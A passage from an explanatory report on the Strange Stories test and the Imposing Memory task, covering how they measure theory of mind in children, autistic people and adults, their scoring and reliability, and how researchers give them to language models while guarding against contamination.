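# The Strange Stories Test and the Imposing Memory Task: Measuring Social Cognition in People and Language Models

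## What the two tests try to measure

The Strange Stories test and the Imposing Memory task are tests of how well a person understands what other people think, want and intend. Both consist of short stories followed by questions. Psychologists wrote them for people, but since 2023 researchers have also given them, or tests modelled on them, to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

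*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) uses a Strange Stories item about a girl who wants a rabbit for Christmas. Her present comes in a box big enough for a rabbit, but she opens it and finds a pile of books. She says she is really happy with the present. Test-takers have to say whether that is true and why she says it. The correct answers are that it is not true and that she wants to spare her parents' feelings.

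One version of the Imposing Memory task has a story about a boy named Sam, who has just moved to a new town and needs stamps for a card to his granny. His classmate Helen sends him to the wrong place. Sam wonders whether she was playing a prank or was confused herself, and he asks another classmate, Pete. Participants then judge statements about the story as true or false. One statement is that Helen thought Sam did not believe she knew where the shop was. Another is that Sam told Pete he had asked Helen, which participants can judge by remembering the story, without working out what anyone was thinking.

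The story about the rabbit requires participants to keep track of very little. Any difficulty comes from the girl's motive, which nobody in the story states and which participants have to infer from what they know about presents, parents and politeness. The story about the stamps is difficult because participants have to keep track of who thinks what about whom.

### Theory of mind and the Sally-Anne task

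Both tests are meant to measure theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions, desires and feelings to others and use them to explain or predict behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 article on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Developmental psychologists then asked the same question about children, and they needed a task that a child could not pass just by knowing the facts.

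In a false-belief task, a character in a story acts on a belief that the participant knows to be wrong. The best-known example is the Sally-Anne task. Sally has a box and Anne has a basket. Sally puts a ball in her box and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to her basket. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for the ball. The right answer is the box. A child who goes by where the ball actually is will say the basket. Sally's belief has to be false because, if Anne left the ball alone, a child with no understanding of Sally's mind would also give the right answer.

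*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) takes two requirements for such tests from the earlier literature. The mental state should differ from the participant's own, and no process simpler than theory of mind should be able to explain a correct answer. The Sally-Anne task meets the first requirement by design. The second is much harder to meet, and a good deal of the argument about language models depends on whether it has been met.

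The task just described is first-order. A second-order version, which Perner and Wimmer introduced in 1985, asks what one character believes about another character's belief. In the version that van Duijn and colleagues used, Sally and Anne are in a park where an ice-cream man has parked his truck by the fountain. Anne runs home for her wallet. The ice-cream man then tells Sally that he is moving to the swings. On the way there he meets Anne and tells her too, but Sally does not know this. Sally runs after Anne but finds only Anne's mother, who says that Anne has picked up her wallet and gone to buy ice cream. The test question is where Sally thinks Anne went.

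The correct answer is the fountain. The truck is going to the swings, and Sally and Anne both believe that it is, so a participant can work out the answer only by considering what Sally believes about Anne's belief. With just two places to choose from, a guess will often be right, so the researchers followed both forms of the task with a justification question, an open "why" whose answer a rater grades. A good answer here is that Sally does not know the ice-cream man spoke to Anne.

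### Why researchers wanted harder tests

Children start to pass the first-order task at around age four and the second-order task one to three years later, according to the review of earlier work in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*. A test that most eight-year-olds pass is of little use for comparing them with teenagers or adults, because scores are too close to the maximum to show differences between those who take it. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect.

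The ceiling caused particular trouble in research on autism. According to one influential account, the core difficulties of autism result from a specific impairment in theory of mind. Happé (1994), in *An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind*, started from the finding that a minority of autistic people passed first-order tasks, and some even passed second-order ones, yet still had serious social difficulties. This seemed to contradict the account. The account might have been wrong, or the tasks might have been too easy to detect the impairment. *Another advanced test of theory of mind* gives the reason for taking the second possibility seriously: second-order tasks have their ceiling at a mental age of about six. An adult who passes one may therefore still have an impaired theory of mind.

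Happé responded by writing more naturalistic stories, the Strange Stories, and giving them to autistic people whom she had grouped by how they did on the older tasks (failed, passed first-order, passed second-order). *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still treats the Strange Stories as the standard measure of advanced theory of mind, and the false-belief task as the standard measure of basic theory of mind.

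The Imposing Memory Task, which Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall published in 1998, avoids the ceiling effect in a different way, by nesting more mental states inside one another than the ice-cream story does. A participant who loses track of a long story may fail for reasons unrelated to understanding minds, so the task also includes plain questions of fact. There is no obvious reason why someone who is good at following nested beliefs should also be good at seeing why a girl is polite about a pile of books, so it seems wise to treat the two tests as measures of related abilities until evidence shows that they measure the same one.

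### Counting the orders

A statement's order of intentionality is the number of mental states nested in it. Researchers in two traditions count these states differently, so their numbers differ by one.

*Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* gives the example of a person named David thinking about a newspaper. The table extends this example by one step.

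| What David thinks | Developmental count | Imposing Memory count |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper is on the table. | Zero-order | First-order |
| Jessica knows that the newspaper is on the table. | First-order | Second-order |
| Jack believes that Jessica knows that the newspaper is on the table. | Second-order | Third-order |
| Lily hopes that Jack believes that Jessica knows that the newspaper is on the table. | Third-order | Fourth-order |

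Developmental psychologists count only the mental states that David attributes to other people, while the Imposing Memory tradition also counts David's own thought. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) state this rule in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*: the first order is the mental state of the person taking the test, and the second order is that person's inference about what someone else thinks or feels. *Theory of Mind after Severe Acquired Brain Injury* describes first-order false belief as "I think that you think", which contains two acts of thinking, but the developmental label counts only the second.

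The Sally-Anne task is first-order for a developmental psychologist but second-order in the Imposing Memory count, which includes the participant's own thought that Sally thinks the ball is in the box. The ice-cream story moves from second-order to third-order for the same reason. Readers who miss this difference will see false contradictions. In the journal version of their paper, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) write that children normally master second-order inferences by four or five. Developmental psychologists give roughly the same age for first-order inferences, by which they mean the same ability.

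Studies that use the Imposing Memory task do not all count levels the same way. *The mentalising test revisited*, a chapter of van Duijn's doctoral thesis, points out that Kinderman and colleagues began at zero in 1998, so their level 1 is level 2 in the count that later became usual. *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* matches the third level of the task with a third-order false-belief task, as if both used one scale. The statement about Helen and the stamps, which van Duijn and colleagues label third-level, already contains three mental states of the characters (Helen thought, Sam did not believe, she knew), without counting the reader's.

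From here on, this report counts orders as the Imposing Memory Task does, by including the test-taker's own mental state. The order of a statement about characters is the number of their nested mental states plus one, so the statement about Helen is fourth-order. The first-order and second-order Sally-Anne tasks keep their usual names, although they require second-order and third-order inferences by this count.

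Reasoning about mental states can reach a high order even when only two people are involved. Van Duijn's thesis, *The lazy mindreader* (2016), discusses an example that Thom Scott-Phillips adapted from Dan Sperber. Mary eats berries in an exaggerated way so that Peter will notice and conclude that they are edible. If Peter sees what she is doing, he thinks that Mary wants him to realise that she is trying to make him believe the berries are edible, which is fifth-order reasoning. Scott-Phillips holds that human communication generally requires reasoning of this depth. Van Duijn disagrees, arguing that people hardly ever work through the layers because common ground and the conventions of language spare them the effort. If he is right, a fifth-order statement on a test requires participants to spell out something they seldom spell out in life, and a low score need not mean that someone is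 bad at dealing with people.

### How a language model takes the test

A model receives the test as a prompt, the text it responds to. Van Duijn and colleagues built each prompt from an instruction, the story and one question. Researchers often keep the wording of the human version. Street and colleagues, for example, asked both people and models to read each story "twice in your head". They also ran a simplified prompt without the preamble to make the task clearer.

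The researchers usually put each question in a fresh prompt and repeat the whole story, so that the model cannot learn from earlier questions. When a "why" question makes no sense without the previous answer, they also include the first question and the model's answer in the prompt.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). At a temperature of zero it picks the most probable token every time, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. Researchers who want reproducible results tend to set the temperature at or near zero. De Haan and colleagues did so where they could, but many recent models do not let the user set it. Such a model's answers can change between runs, which makes a single run weaker evidence.

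The format of the test also depends on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. To test base models on the Sally-Anne task, van Duijn and colleagues had to turn the question into an unfinished sentence about where Sally will look. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and receives rewards based on people's rankings of possible responses. It can answer the questions in roughly the form given to children. Comparing a base model with an instruction-tuned one therefore also means, in part, comparing two formats of the test.

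Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5, are trained through reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers can grade these steps too, and de Haan and colleagues accepted them in place of a separate answer to the "why" question when a model displayed them. However, some companies provide only a summary of the steps.

### Contamination

The psychology paper that the story of Sally and Anne comes from is very probably in a language model's training data, whereas a seven-year-old who hears the story has almost certainly not read the paper. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It undermines a test because a model that repeats a remembered answer gets the same score as a model that works the answer out. Street and colleagues cite OpenAI's own report that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection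 of test tasks, had ended up in GPT-4's training data.

In the simplest case, a model could have seen verbatim copies of the test stories in training. It could also learn the outline of the Sally-Anne story (someone leaves, an object is moved, and the correct answer is the old location) and apply it to any story with the same structure. Replacing the ball with a marble would not prevent this. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore tested models on the original items, on versions with new names and objects, and on entirely new scenarios that kept only the phenomenon being tested, such as irony or a second-order false belief.

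Other researchers write all their items from scratch. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks by hand for a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski. This works as long as the items are not publicly available. Street and colleagues left their new stories out of the 2024 preprint and offered them only on request, to keep them out of future models' training data. The 2026 journal version includes the full set in its supplementary material. The stories could not have been in the training data of the five models in the study, but they might be in the training data of models trained after their publication.

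## The Strange Stories test

Autistic people who pass false-belief tasks but still struggle socially may have found a strategy that works for those tasks and little else. The tasks make it plain who saw what, but in ordinary life people have to notice this for themselves.

To test this possibility, Happé wrote stories about everyday situations in which people say things they do not mean literally. Someone might call a hideous dress nice to spare the wearer's feelings, to trick her into going out in it, to be sarcastic or to be funny. The words are the same in each case, so a listener needs the context to work out the motive. Happé tried to make the context clear enough that most people would interpret each story the same way.

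### The stories and the questions

The test has 24 stories, two for each of twelve types: lie, white lie, joke, pretence, sarcasm, figure of speech, persuasion, double bluff, misunderstanding, forgetting, contrary emotions, and appearance versus reality. In one lie story, Anna breaks her mother's vase and blames the dog. In a persuasion story, Mrs Smith loves her kittens but tells a hesitant buyer that she will have to drown them if nobody takes them.

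The twelve types do not include faux pas, in which a speaker embarrasses or hurts someone without realising it. Researchers test faux pas with a separate set of stories. People probably confuse the two tests because researchers often give them together.

Each story came with a picture and two main questions. The first, "Was it true, what X said?", checked comprehension. If a participant got it wrong, the experimenter reread the story until the participant seemed to understand. The second, "Why did X say that?", was the test itself. Autistic participants and those with intellectual disabilities heard the stories read aloud and kept the text in front of them, so they had little to memorise.

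Happé also wrote six control stories about physical events. In one, Sally sows vegetable seeds, birds eat them all, and the participant has to explain why she will have no vegetables.

She marked each "why" answer as right or wrong, and separately as mental or physical. In one of the jokes, James meets Claire's enormous dog and tells her she has an elephant. "He's just joking" is a mental explanation and "the dog is big like an elephant" is a physical one, but both are correct.

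### The captured soldier

The best-known double-bluff story is about a Blue army soldier captured by the Red army. The Reds want to find his army's tanks, which they know are either by the sea or in the mountains. They are sure he will lie to protect the tanks. The soldier is brave and clever, and he does not intend to let the Reds find the tanks, which are really in the mountains. When the Reds ask him where the tanks are, he says they are in the mountains.

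His statement is true, which makes this an odd story in a test about things people do not mean literally. A reader who considers only the facts will think that he has betrayed his army. To see why he has not, the reader has to follow the beliefs on both sides:

1. The Reds believe that the prisoner wants to save the tanks and will therefore lie.
2. When he says "the mountains", they will conclude that the tanks are by the sea and search there.
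3. The prisoner knows that they expect a lie, so he can predict this.
4. He tells the truth because he wants them to believe something false.

The first step is in the text almost word for word, and the reader has to infer the other three. Happé describes the key thought ("he knows they think he will lie") as third-order, but it is fourth-order by the Imposing Memory Task's way of counting.

Unlike Happé's marking, the guide in *Revisiting the Strange Stories* (White, Hill and colleagues, 2009) separates full explanations from vague ones. It gives each answer two, one or no points. For the captured soldier story, the points are as follows.

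| Points | What the answer refers to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The Reds' disbelief and their search in the wrong place, the prisoner's awareness of this, or a double bluff | "He knows they won't believe him" |
| 1 | The outcome he wants, or simply misleading the Reds | "To save his army's tanks" |
| 0 | A motive that misses the double bluff | "He was scared" |

The two-point example is from Happé's list of sample answers, and the other two follow the guide. "To mislead them" earns only one point, although it is correct and mentions an intention. An ordinary lie would also be meant to mislead, so the answer doesn't explain why the prisoner chose the truth. One of Happé's autistic participants, who had passed the second-order false-belief tasks, answered that "he just wanted to tell the truth", which would score zero under this guide.

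Other researchers use the same three marks but award them by different rules. In *Theory-of-mind in individuals with Alström syndrome is related to executive functions*, a correct physical explanation earns one point. *Promoting Mentalizing in Pupils by Acting on Teachers* adds separate points for the comprehension questions. *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of tests for clinical use, describes a scheme in which a two-point answer refers to both thoughts and feelings. Read strictly, that scheme would give a perfect explanation of the soldier's reasoning only one point, because that reasoning hardly involves feelings. Two studies can therefore report the same percentage for answers of different quality, even after their marks are converted to a common scale.

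### What Happé found

Happé tested 24 autistic people, of whom six had failed first-order false-belief tasks and eighteen had passed. From the eighteen she picked two groups of six with consistent results. One group had passed only the first-order tasks, and the other had also passed the second-order tasks. She compared them with adults and children without autism and with people who had intellectual disabilities.

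| Group | People | Mean age | Mean score out of 24 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10 | 20.5 | 23.7 | 22–24 |
| Children | 26 | 8.6 | 21.0 | 11–24 |
| People with intellectual disabilities | 13 | 19.4 | 21.4 | 17–24 |
| Autistic, passed second-order tasks | 6 | 17.7 | 20.0 | 17–21 |
| Autistic, passed first-order tasks only | 6 | 16.7 | 12.8 | 9–16 |
| Autistic, failed first-order tasks | 6 | 17.6 | 7.5 | 6–9 |

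The scores of the three autistic groups barely overlap. People who did better on stories about hidden objects and deception also did better at explaining jokes, threats and white lies, which suggests that the older tasks had measured a real ability. Low verbal ability does not seem to explain the poor scores. The autistic participants who failed the first-order tasks had a mean verbal IQ of 62, while the participants with intellectual disabilities averaged 57, on a different verbal test, and scored almost fourteen points higher on the stories.

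The evidence that the stories pick up difficulties that second-order tasks miss is weaker. The six autistic participants who had passed those tasks scored below the ten adults, but their totals were similar to those of the children and of the people with intellectual disabilities. Happé argues that adults are the right comparison because these autistic participants had IQs in the normal range and all but one were at least sixteen. All six gave at least one wrong mental explanation, while none of the adults did. However, both groups were small, and at least seven of the adults were still at school or university. Happé also notes that the adults probably had higher IQs and that the comparison needs repeating with a less able group.

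The eighteen more able autistic participants gave mental explanations about as often as the people with intellectual disabilities (15.9 against 16.5 times out of 24), but theirs were wrong much more often. A participant who had failed the first-order tasks explained 15 of the 24 stories by saying that the character was having a joke. Others gave elaborate physical causes. One said that the girl who got encyclopedias instead of a rabbit was pleased "because the book was all about rabbits", and a man with a verbal IQ of 100 explained the pretend banana telephone by saying that some cordless phones look like fruit. A rater therefore has to check that the explanation fits the story, not just look for words like "think" and "want", which language models produce easily.

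Later studies found a similar pattern. In *Performance of Children and Adolescents with Asperger Syndrome or High-functioning Autism*, Kaland, Callesen and colleagues gave three advanced tests to 21 young people with these diagnoses and 20 others. Those with the diagnoses did worse on all three. When Kaland's group replicated the Strange Stories study in 2005, young people with Asperger syndrome and normal intelligence gave fewer correct mental explanations than others their age but did well on the physical stories.

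### Harder control stories

Happé's physical stories were so easy that nobody in any group scored below five out of six, and good scores on them therefore prove little. An autistic participant might do well on them and still fail the Strange Stories because of trouble combining information across a longer or subtler text. Happé raised this possibility, and to test it researchers needed control stories as hard as the Strange Stories.

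White and colleagues began with a pilot study that used eight mental-state stories, eight physical stories and eight passages of unlinked sentences from a 1995 brain-imaging experiment. The 39 autistic children did worse than the 41 other children on all three, but the gap was widest on the mental-state stories. Both types of control passage had flaws. Some of the physical stories required knowledge that few children have, and children could guess the answers to the yes-or-no questions about the unlinked sentences.

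For the main experiment, the researchers kept the eight mental-state stories, replaced the hardest physical ones and turned the yes-or-no questions into open ones. They also wrote new stories about animals and natural events, and matched all the story sets for difficulty. A child who does badly on the mental-state stories but well on one of the controls probably does not have the problem listed in the last column.

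| Control set | Example | Problem it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Bob is over five feet tall and Jim is much smaller. Why does only Bob go on a ride with a five-foot height limit? | Trouble thinking about people in general |
| Animal | Why do penguins in a huddle keep changing places? | Trouble thinking about living things that act |
| Nature | Dark clouds gather over a park. Why does the empty fountain start to spout water? | Trouble combining information and drawing inferences |
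| Unlinked sentences | One of several unrelated sentences is about Tommy and his presents. Why did Tommy get out of bed? | Trouble understanding or remembering a sentence |

The researchers tested 45 autistic children and 27 controls, aged seven to twelve, and adjusted the scores for age and IQ. The autistic children did worse than the controls on the mental-state, human and animal stories, with the largest gap on the mental-state ones. The groups did not differ significantly on the nature stories or the unlinked sentences. Most of the gap came from 15 autistic children who had done very badly on a separate set of theory-of-mind tests. The other 30 did not differ significantly from the controls on any type of story or on the unlinked sentences.

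The nature stories provide the best evidence that the test measures more than reading comprehension, since these children could combine clues and draw inferences when the subject was the weather. (They did the animal and nature stories about four months after the rest, which makes the comparison a little less clean.)

However, children with poor theory of mind found the human stories harder, even though a child can answer the question about Bob and Jim by comparing two heights with a sign. White and colleagues suggest that most readers think about characters' minds even when they don't need to, and that this helps them follow the story. Alternatively, understanding living agents may be one of the skills that theory of mind depends on. Either way, a control story about people may still involve mind-reading, so White and colleagues recommend the nature stories as the comparison for text comprehension.

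### How reliable the scores are

Open answers need a human judge, so frequent disagreement between judges would be a serious weakness, but they mostly agree. In Happé's study, a second rater who knew neither the hypothesis nor the participants' diagnoses gave the same ratings as the first in 92 to 100% of cases, depending on the type of story. White and colleagues report agreement of .89 in the pilot and .81 in the main experiment, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Systems for Automated Measurement*, Devine, Kovatchev and colleagues (2023) trained their raters with examples and feedback, and agreement ranged from .85 to 1.00 on five Strange Stories. They also trained a neural network on the marked answers of 1,135 children. Its agreement with human raters averaged .86 on the answers of another 1,020 children to these stories and to questions about silent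 film clips.

The test may be a poor measure if its stories have little to do with one another, even when raters agree on every answer. Devine and colleagues looked for a single factor (a shared source of variation) behind scores on the five stories and six questions about the clips. They found one, but it accounted for only about 57% of the variation in children's total scores. The rest came from peculiarities of individual items and from chance. They advise against relying on single items. They also advise against simply adding up the marks, as most studies do.

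Scores on the common factor are fairly stable over time. In *Measuring theory of mind across middle childhood*, Devine and Hughes gave 460 children the same two tasks twice, a month apart, and the children's factor scores on the two occasions correlated above .80.

Adults, however, tend to score close to the maximum. The adults in Happé's study averaged 23.7 out of 24. White and colleagues used only the eight mental-state stories from the imaging study, which its designers had chosen as the most demanding, but 85% of the non-autistic adults in their pilot still scored at least 12 out of 16. *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2024) reviewed 273 studies that used 75 measures and found ceiling effects throughout. It also found little evidence that the measures were reliable or valid, largely because researchers seldom report such evidence.

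Children score further below the maximum than adults do. O'Hare, Bremner and colleagues (2009), in *A Clinical Assessment Tool for Advanced Theory of Mind Performance*, tested 140 children aged five to twelve. Scores rose with age, and the youngest earned about a third of the available points, though the persuasion stories were too hard for them. The test is therefore most informative for children of primary-school age. For older people, *A new measure of social understanding in adolescents and adults* offers the Birmingham Advanced Mindreading Stories as a replacement, which young people helped to write.

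### One ability or several?

Most of the evidence for a single ability comes from Devine and his colleagues. In *Silent Films and Strange Stories*, Devine and Hughes tested 230 children aged eight to thirteen and found that all items from both tasks reflected one common factor. The study of 460 children and the two large samples from 2023 produced the same result.

In the second of those large samples, Devine and colleagues also tested whether the factor merely reflected how much children wrote or a habit of mentioning thoughts and feelings. The factor was still there after they allowed for the length of the answers. When they re-marked the answers for mental-state words alone, whether or not the words suited the story, the single factor no longer fitted the data well.

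Teachers also rated children with higher theory-of-mind scores as more socially competent with their classmates. The association was modest, at .28 after adjusting for age, vocabulary, gender, special educational needs and eligibility for free school meals, but a much stronger one would be surprising for a test that takes about fifteen minutes.

In *What does the Strange Stories test measure?*, Nawaz, Lewis and colleagues (2023) gave misunderstanding, persuasion, white-lie and double-bluff stories to 210 children in Pakistan and 46 in Britain, and found two factors instead of one. The two double-bluff stories belonged to different factors, and so did the two misunderstanding stories, so the story types may not be meaningful categories.

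The double-bluff stories suggest a reason. In the version White and colleagues printed, the companion to the captured-soldier story is about Simon, a notorious liar who has hidden his brother Jim's ping-pong paddle. Simon says the paddle is under his bed, and the participant has to explain why Jim will look in the cupboard. "Because Jim knows that Simon lies" earns full marks. Simon tells an ordinary lie and Jim sees through it, so the story involves no double bluff. The soldier's story is harder to follow because he has to predict how his captors will interpret his words.

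The two sets of findings can be reconciled. Devine and colleagues tested far more children, but the links they found between individual stories and the common factor were only moderate (.36 to .62 in the first sample). A shared ability can therefore show up across many stories even when scores on any two show little relation to each other, especially in a smaller sample from different cultures. It seems sensible to treat a total over many stories as some evidence of a general ability, and a score on one or two stories as very little. The same caution applies to claims that a person or a language model is good at white lies but bad at double bluffs.

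Language ability accounts for part of the score. In White and colleagues' pilot, children with larger vocabularies did better on the stories, with correlations of .40 or more. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng, 2024) cites a review by Osterhaus and Bosacki that found an average correlation of .376 between language skills and advanced theory-of-mind tests. Some correlation is expected, because the test consists of reading a story and explaining it in words. But language ability is far from a complete explanation, given how well Happé's participants with intellectual disabilities did.

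Comparisons with other theory-of-mind tests have given mixed results. Among White and colleagues' autistic children, scores on the mental-state stories correlated at .42 with a set of twelve simpler tests, after allowing for age and IQ. Montgomery and colleagues describe two studies with conflicting results. In the first, Hayward and Homer found almost no correlation (.06) between the Strange Stories and second-order false-belief tasks in 107 children, though many of the children had trouble understanding the stories and only some of the items were usable. In the second, a study of 466 children, Osterhaus and colleagues found that the Strange Stories, higher-order false-belief tasks and a test of reading expressions from people's eyes shared one factor. Reasoning about ambiguity and recognising breaches of social norms formed separate factors, so theory of mind as a whole did not emerge as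 a single ability.

Montgomery and colleagues then gave five measures to 207 young adults. Most correlations between the measures were very weak. The strongest was between the Strange Stories and a higher-order false-belief task with questions up to the seventh order. The factor behind that correlation was more closely tied to vocabulary than to executive function, the skills people use to control their attention and impulses.

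## The Imposing Memory task

Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall wanted to know whether people who are bad at working out what others think are also quick to blame them when things go wrong. This tendency to blame others varies among healthy people and, when strong, is associated with paranoia. To look for a link among healthy people, they needed a theory of mind test on which adults would make mistakes.

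Their test had five stories about social situations. After each story, participants read pairs of statements and chose which one in each pair was right. Some pairs were about what the characters thought, wanted or knew, and others were about plain facts. The 77 participants were undergraduates, and 46 of them also filled in a questionnaire about the causes of good and bad events.

Van Duijn reproduces the graph of the students' errors. On the questions about mental states, the error rate rose slowly, if at all, up to the fifth order and then steeply at the sixth. The memory questions showed no such jump. This result is the basis for the claim that most adults can follow five orders of intentionality but not six. (The 1998 paper counts from zero, so the jump is at its level 5.) The limit was an average. Some students seemed to reach theirs at the fourth order, and others coped with the sixth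 or beyond.

Students who made more errors about mental states were also more inclined to blame other people for bad events, as the researchers had suspected.

### An example

The story below is new and much shorter than the real ones, but its questions follow the same plan.

> Leila is organising a surprise party for Omar on Saturday at an Italian restaurant. On Monday, in the canteen, she tells Jonas about it while they wait for soup. Omar is standing behind them and hears everything. On Tuesday he stops Jonas by the lift and tells him what he heard. He would hate to disappoint Leila, who is sure her secret is safe, so he asks Jonas not to tell her. Jonas promises and takes the lift to the third floor.

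| Order | Statement about minds | Matched memory statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Omar knows about the party. (True) | The party is on Saturday at an Italian restaurant. (True) |
| 3 | Leila thinks that Omar knows about the party. (False) | On Tuesday, Omar stopped Jonas in the canteen. (False) |
| 4 | Omar wants Leila to think that he knows about the party. (False) | Leila told Jonas about the party on Monday, in the canteen, while they waited for soup. (True) |
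| 5 | Jonas knows that Omar wants Leila to think that Omar does not know about the party. (True) | After Omar stopped him by the lift on Tuesday, Jonas took it to the second floor. (False) |

The fifth-order statement attributes four mental states to the characters (Jonas knows, Omar wants, Leila thinks, Omar does not know), and the participant's own judgement is the fifth. The memory statement beside it contains five facts.

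Answering the questions about minds requires remembering the story. A participant who forgets that Omar was in the canteen may get even the second-order question wrong. But if people failed at the higher orders only because they could not remember that many details, their errors on the memory questions should rise too. In the 1998 study, only the errors about minds rose steeply, so the researchers concluded that nested mental states are difficult in themselves and not just hard to remember.

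### Memory and mind-reading scores

The two scores are nevertheless related. *The relationship between subconstructs of empathy and general cognitive ability* (Inzunza, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports results from an earlier study in which 78 police students took a Swedish version with three stories. They made an average of 5.8 errors on 30 statements about minds (19%) and 4.8 errors on 36 memory statements (13%). The scores correlated at .42.

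That figure probably understates the connection, because random error in the mind-reading and memory scores weakens the correlation between them. Inzunza and colleagues gave two of the stories to 157 police students and estimated the reliability of the scores at .57 for the mind-reading questions and .68 for the memory questions, where 1 would mean no random error. If the longer test was a little more reliable, as longer tests usually are, the underlying correlation would be around .6. Much of what looks like skill at mind-reading on this task may therefore be skill at remembering stories.

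Stiller and Dunbar's *Perspective-taking and memory capacity predict social network size* (2007) provides better evidence that the scores measure different things. Mind-reading scores better explained the size of people's support cliques, the innermost circle of friends, while memory scores better explained the size of their sympathy groups, a wider circle of frequent contacts. If both scores measured the same ability, it would be unclear why they predicted the sizes of different circles.

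The link with friendship does not seem to extend to everyone a person knows. Hirashima and Igarashi (2022) asked 175 Japanese undergraduates about their contacts on the messaging app LINE. Those who rated themselves better at understanding others had slightly more one-to-one chats (a correlation of .15) but no more group chats or contacts overall. These were self-ratings, and Hirashima and Igarashi recommend repeating the study with a performance test such as the Imposing Memory task.

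Lewis and colleagues reported in 2011 that people who scored higher on the task had more grey matter in a part of the prefrontal cortex associated with social functioning. A later experiment timed 39 people's answers and scanned the brains of 17 people during the task. Questions about minds took longer to answer than memory questions of matched complexity, and higher-order questions about minds placed disproportionate demands on brain regions associated with theory of mind.

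### Adolescents and adults

Not every study finds the steep rise in errors at the sixth order. For *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, Valle, Massaro and colleagues tested 110 Italians: 47 aged about 14, 43 aged about 17 and 20 university students. Their average scores were as follows.

| Order | Level in the study | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 98.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 97.0% |
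| 4 | 3 | 84.0% |
| 5 | 4 | 86.8% |
| 6 | 5 | 85.5% |

(The study's own levels leave out the participant's mental state.)

Scores fell at the fourth order and then stayed roughly level. The sixth-order result is weak evidence because the spread of scores matches what a single question per person would produce, and a guess would have been right half the time. Still, the results don't suggest a limit at the fifth order.

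The older participants did better overall, but the age difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for working memory and language comprehension. Total scores on the task correlated with working memory at .25. Scores on the fourth-order questions correlated at only .20 with scores on a new fourth-order false-belief task, and this correlation was no longer significant after the same adjustment. Valle and colleagues take it as a sign that both tasks measure theory of mind, but it is too small to give that view much support.

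### Long sentences and easy memory questions

Researchers have since adapted the task for children, and Street and colleagues wrote 140 new statements to compare adults with language models. Most of the criticism concerns the older versions for adults.

The higher-order questions are long and grammatically unusual. Van Duijn searched a ten-million-word collection of spoken Dutch for sentences with four or more nested clauses about mental states and found none. Participants may therefore know who thinks what and still get lost in the question. The stories are easier to follow because they spread the same thoughts over several sentences.

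Memory questions seldom have this difficulty. In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) counted the clauses nested inside other clauses in 100 questions. The median was two for questions about minds and zero for memory questions. Some brain-imaging studies subtract activity during memory questions from activity during questions about minds, so the difference may partly reflect the effort of reading more complicated sentences.

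Van Duijn also points out that participants can reject a false memory statement after spotting one wrong detail, but often can't take this shortcut with a chain of thoughts, because each thought is about the next. In the example above, anyone who remembers that Jonas went to the third floor can ignore the rest of the last memory statement.

It is also unclear what counts as one fact. Van Duijn counts two in a statement that the post office was closed because it had moved to Bold Street, but "closed", "moved" and "Bold Street" could make three. He takes this statement from an unpublished pilot study by Rachel Brown, in which 25 adults heard each story twice and then judged statements as true or false. Brown's version of the post-office story has statements about minds up to the sixth order, but none of its memory statements contains more than four facts by van Duijn's count. The story therefore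 has no matched memory question at the depth where the limit is supposed to lie.

### Guessing and the answer key

When a question has only two possible answers, guessing earns half marks unless researchers correct for it. Brown told her participants not to guess and to choose "false" if they could not answer from the story. The precaution was reasonable, but it works badly with the answers to her post-office questions.

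| Order | Correct answers | Score for answering "false" every time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | False, false | 100% |
| 3 | False, false | 100% |
| 4 | True, false | 50% |
| 5 | True, true | 0% |
| 6 | True, true | 0% |

A participant who gives up on the difficult statements and follows the instruction will get them all wrong. The result will look like a limit on mind-reading, even if the wording was all that confused the participant. Other stories may be better balanced, so this does not disprove the limit, but researchers need to check the balance at each order, not just over the whole test. In a later study, van Duijn and others scored only the true statements, which require people to check every part.

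Some questions have no clear answer. In Brown's version, Sam is an office worker who needs a tax disc for his car, and his colleague Henry, the office prankster, sends him to the wrong place. Readers never learn Henry's motive, so the instruction makes "false" the right choice for the statement "Henry wanted to play a trick", and 23 of the 25 participants chose it. Readers also never learn whether Henry knew that Sam believed he knew where the post office was, but the answer key marks that statement "true". The eight participants who chose "false" may have lost track of the nested thoughts or just followed the instruction.

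O'Grady and colleagues judged seven of their 50 questions about minds to be unanswerable. They had to get the questions from Dunbar because the only version published in full was for children. Without the questions, other researchers could not check whether two studies had given people equally difficult tests.

Thirteen of the 50 questions also had fewer levels of nesting than they appeared to. One of these joins what Simon imagines about Betty, about Edward and about Jim into one long sentence. Participants can check each part separately, so they don't have to follow the four nested thoughts that the question is meant to test. O'Grady and colleagues would drop such questions. Van Duijn thinks they may be better tests of whether people understood the story, since stories link characters' thoughts in the same loose way, but he agrees that they should not be treated as equal in difficulty to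 questions where each thought is nested inside another.

### How deeply people reason

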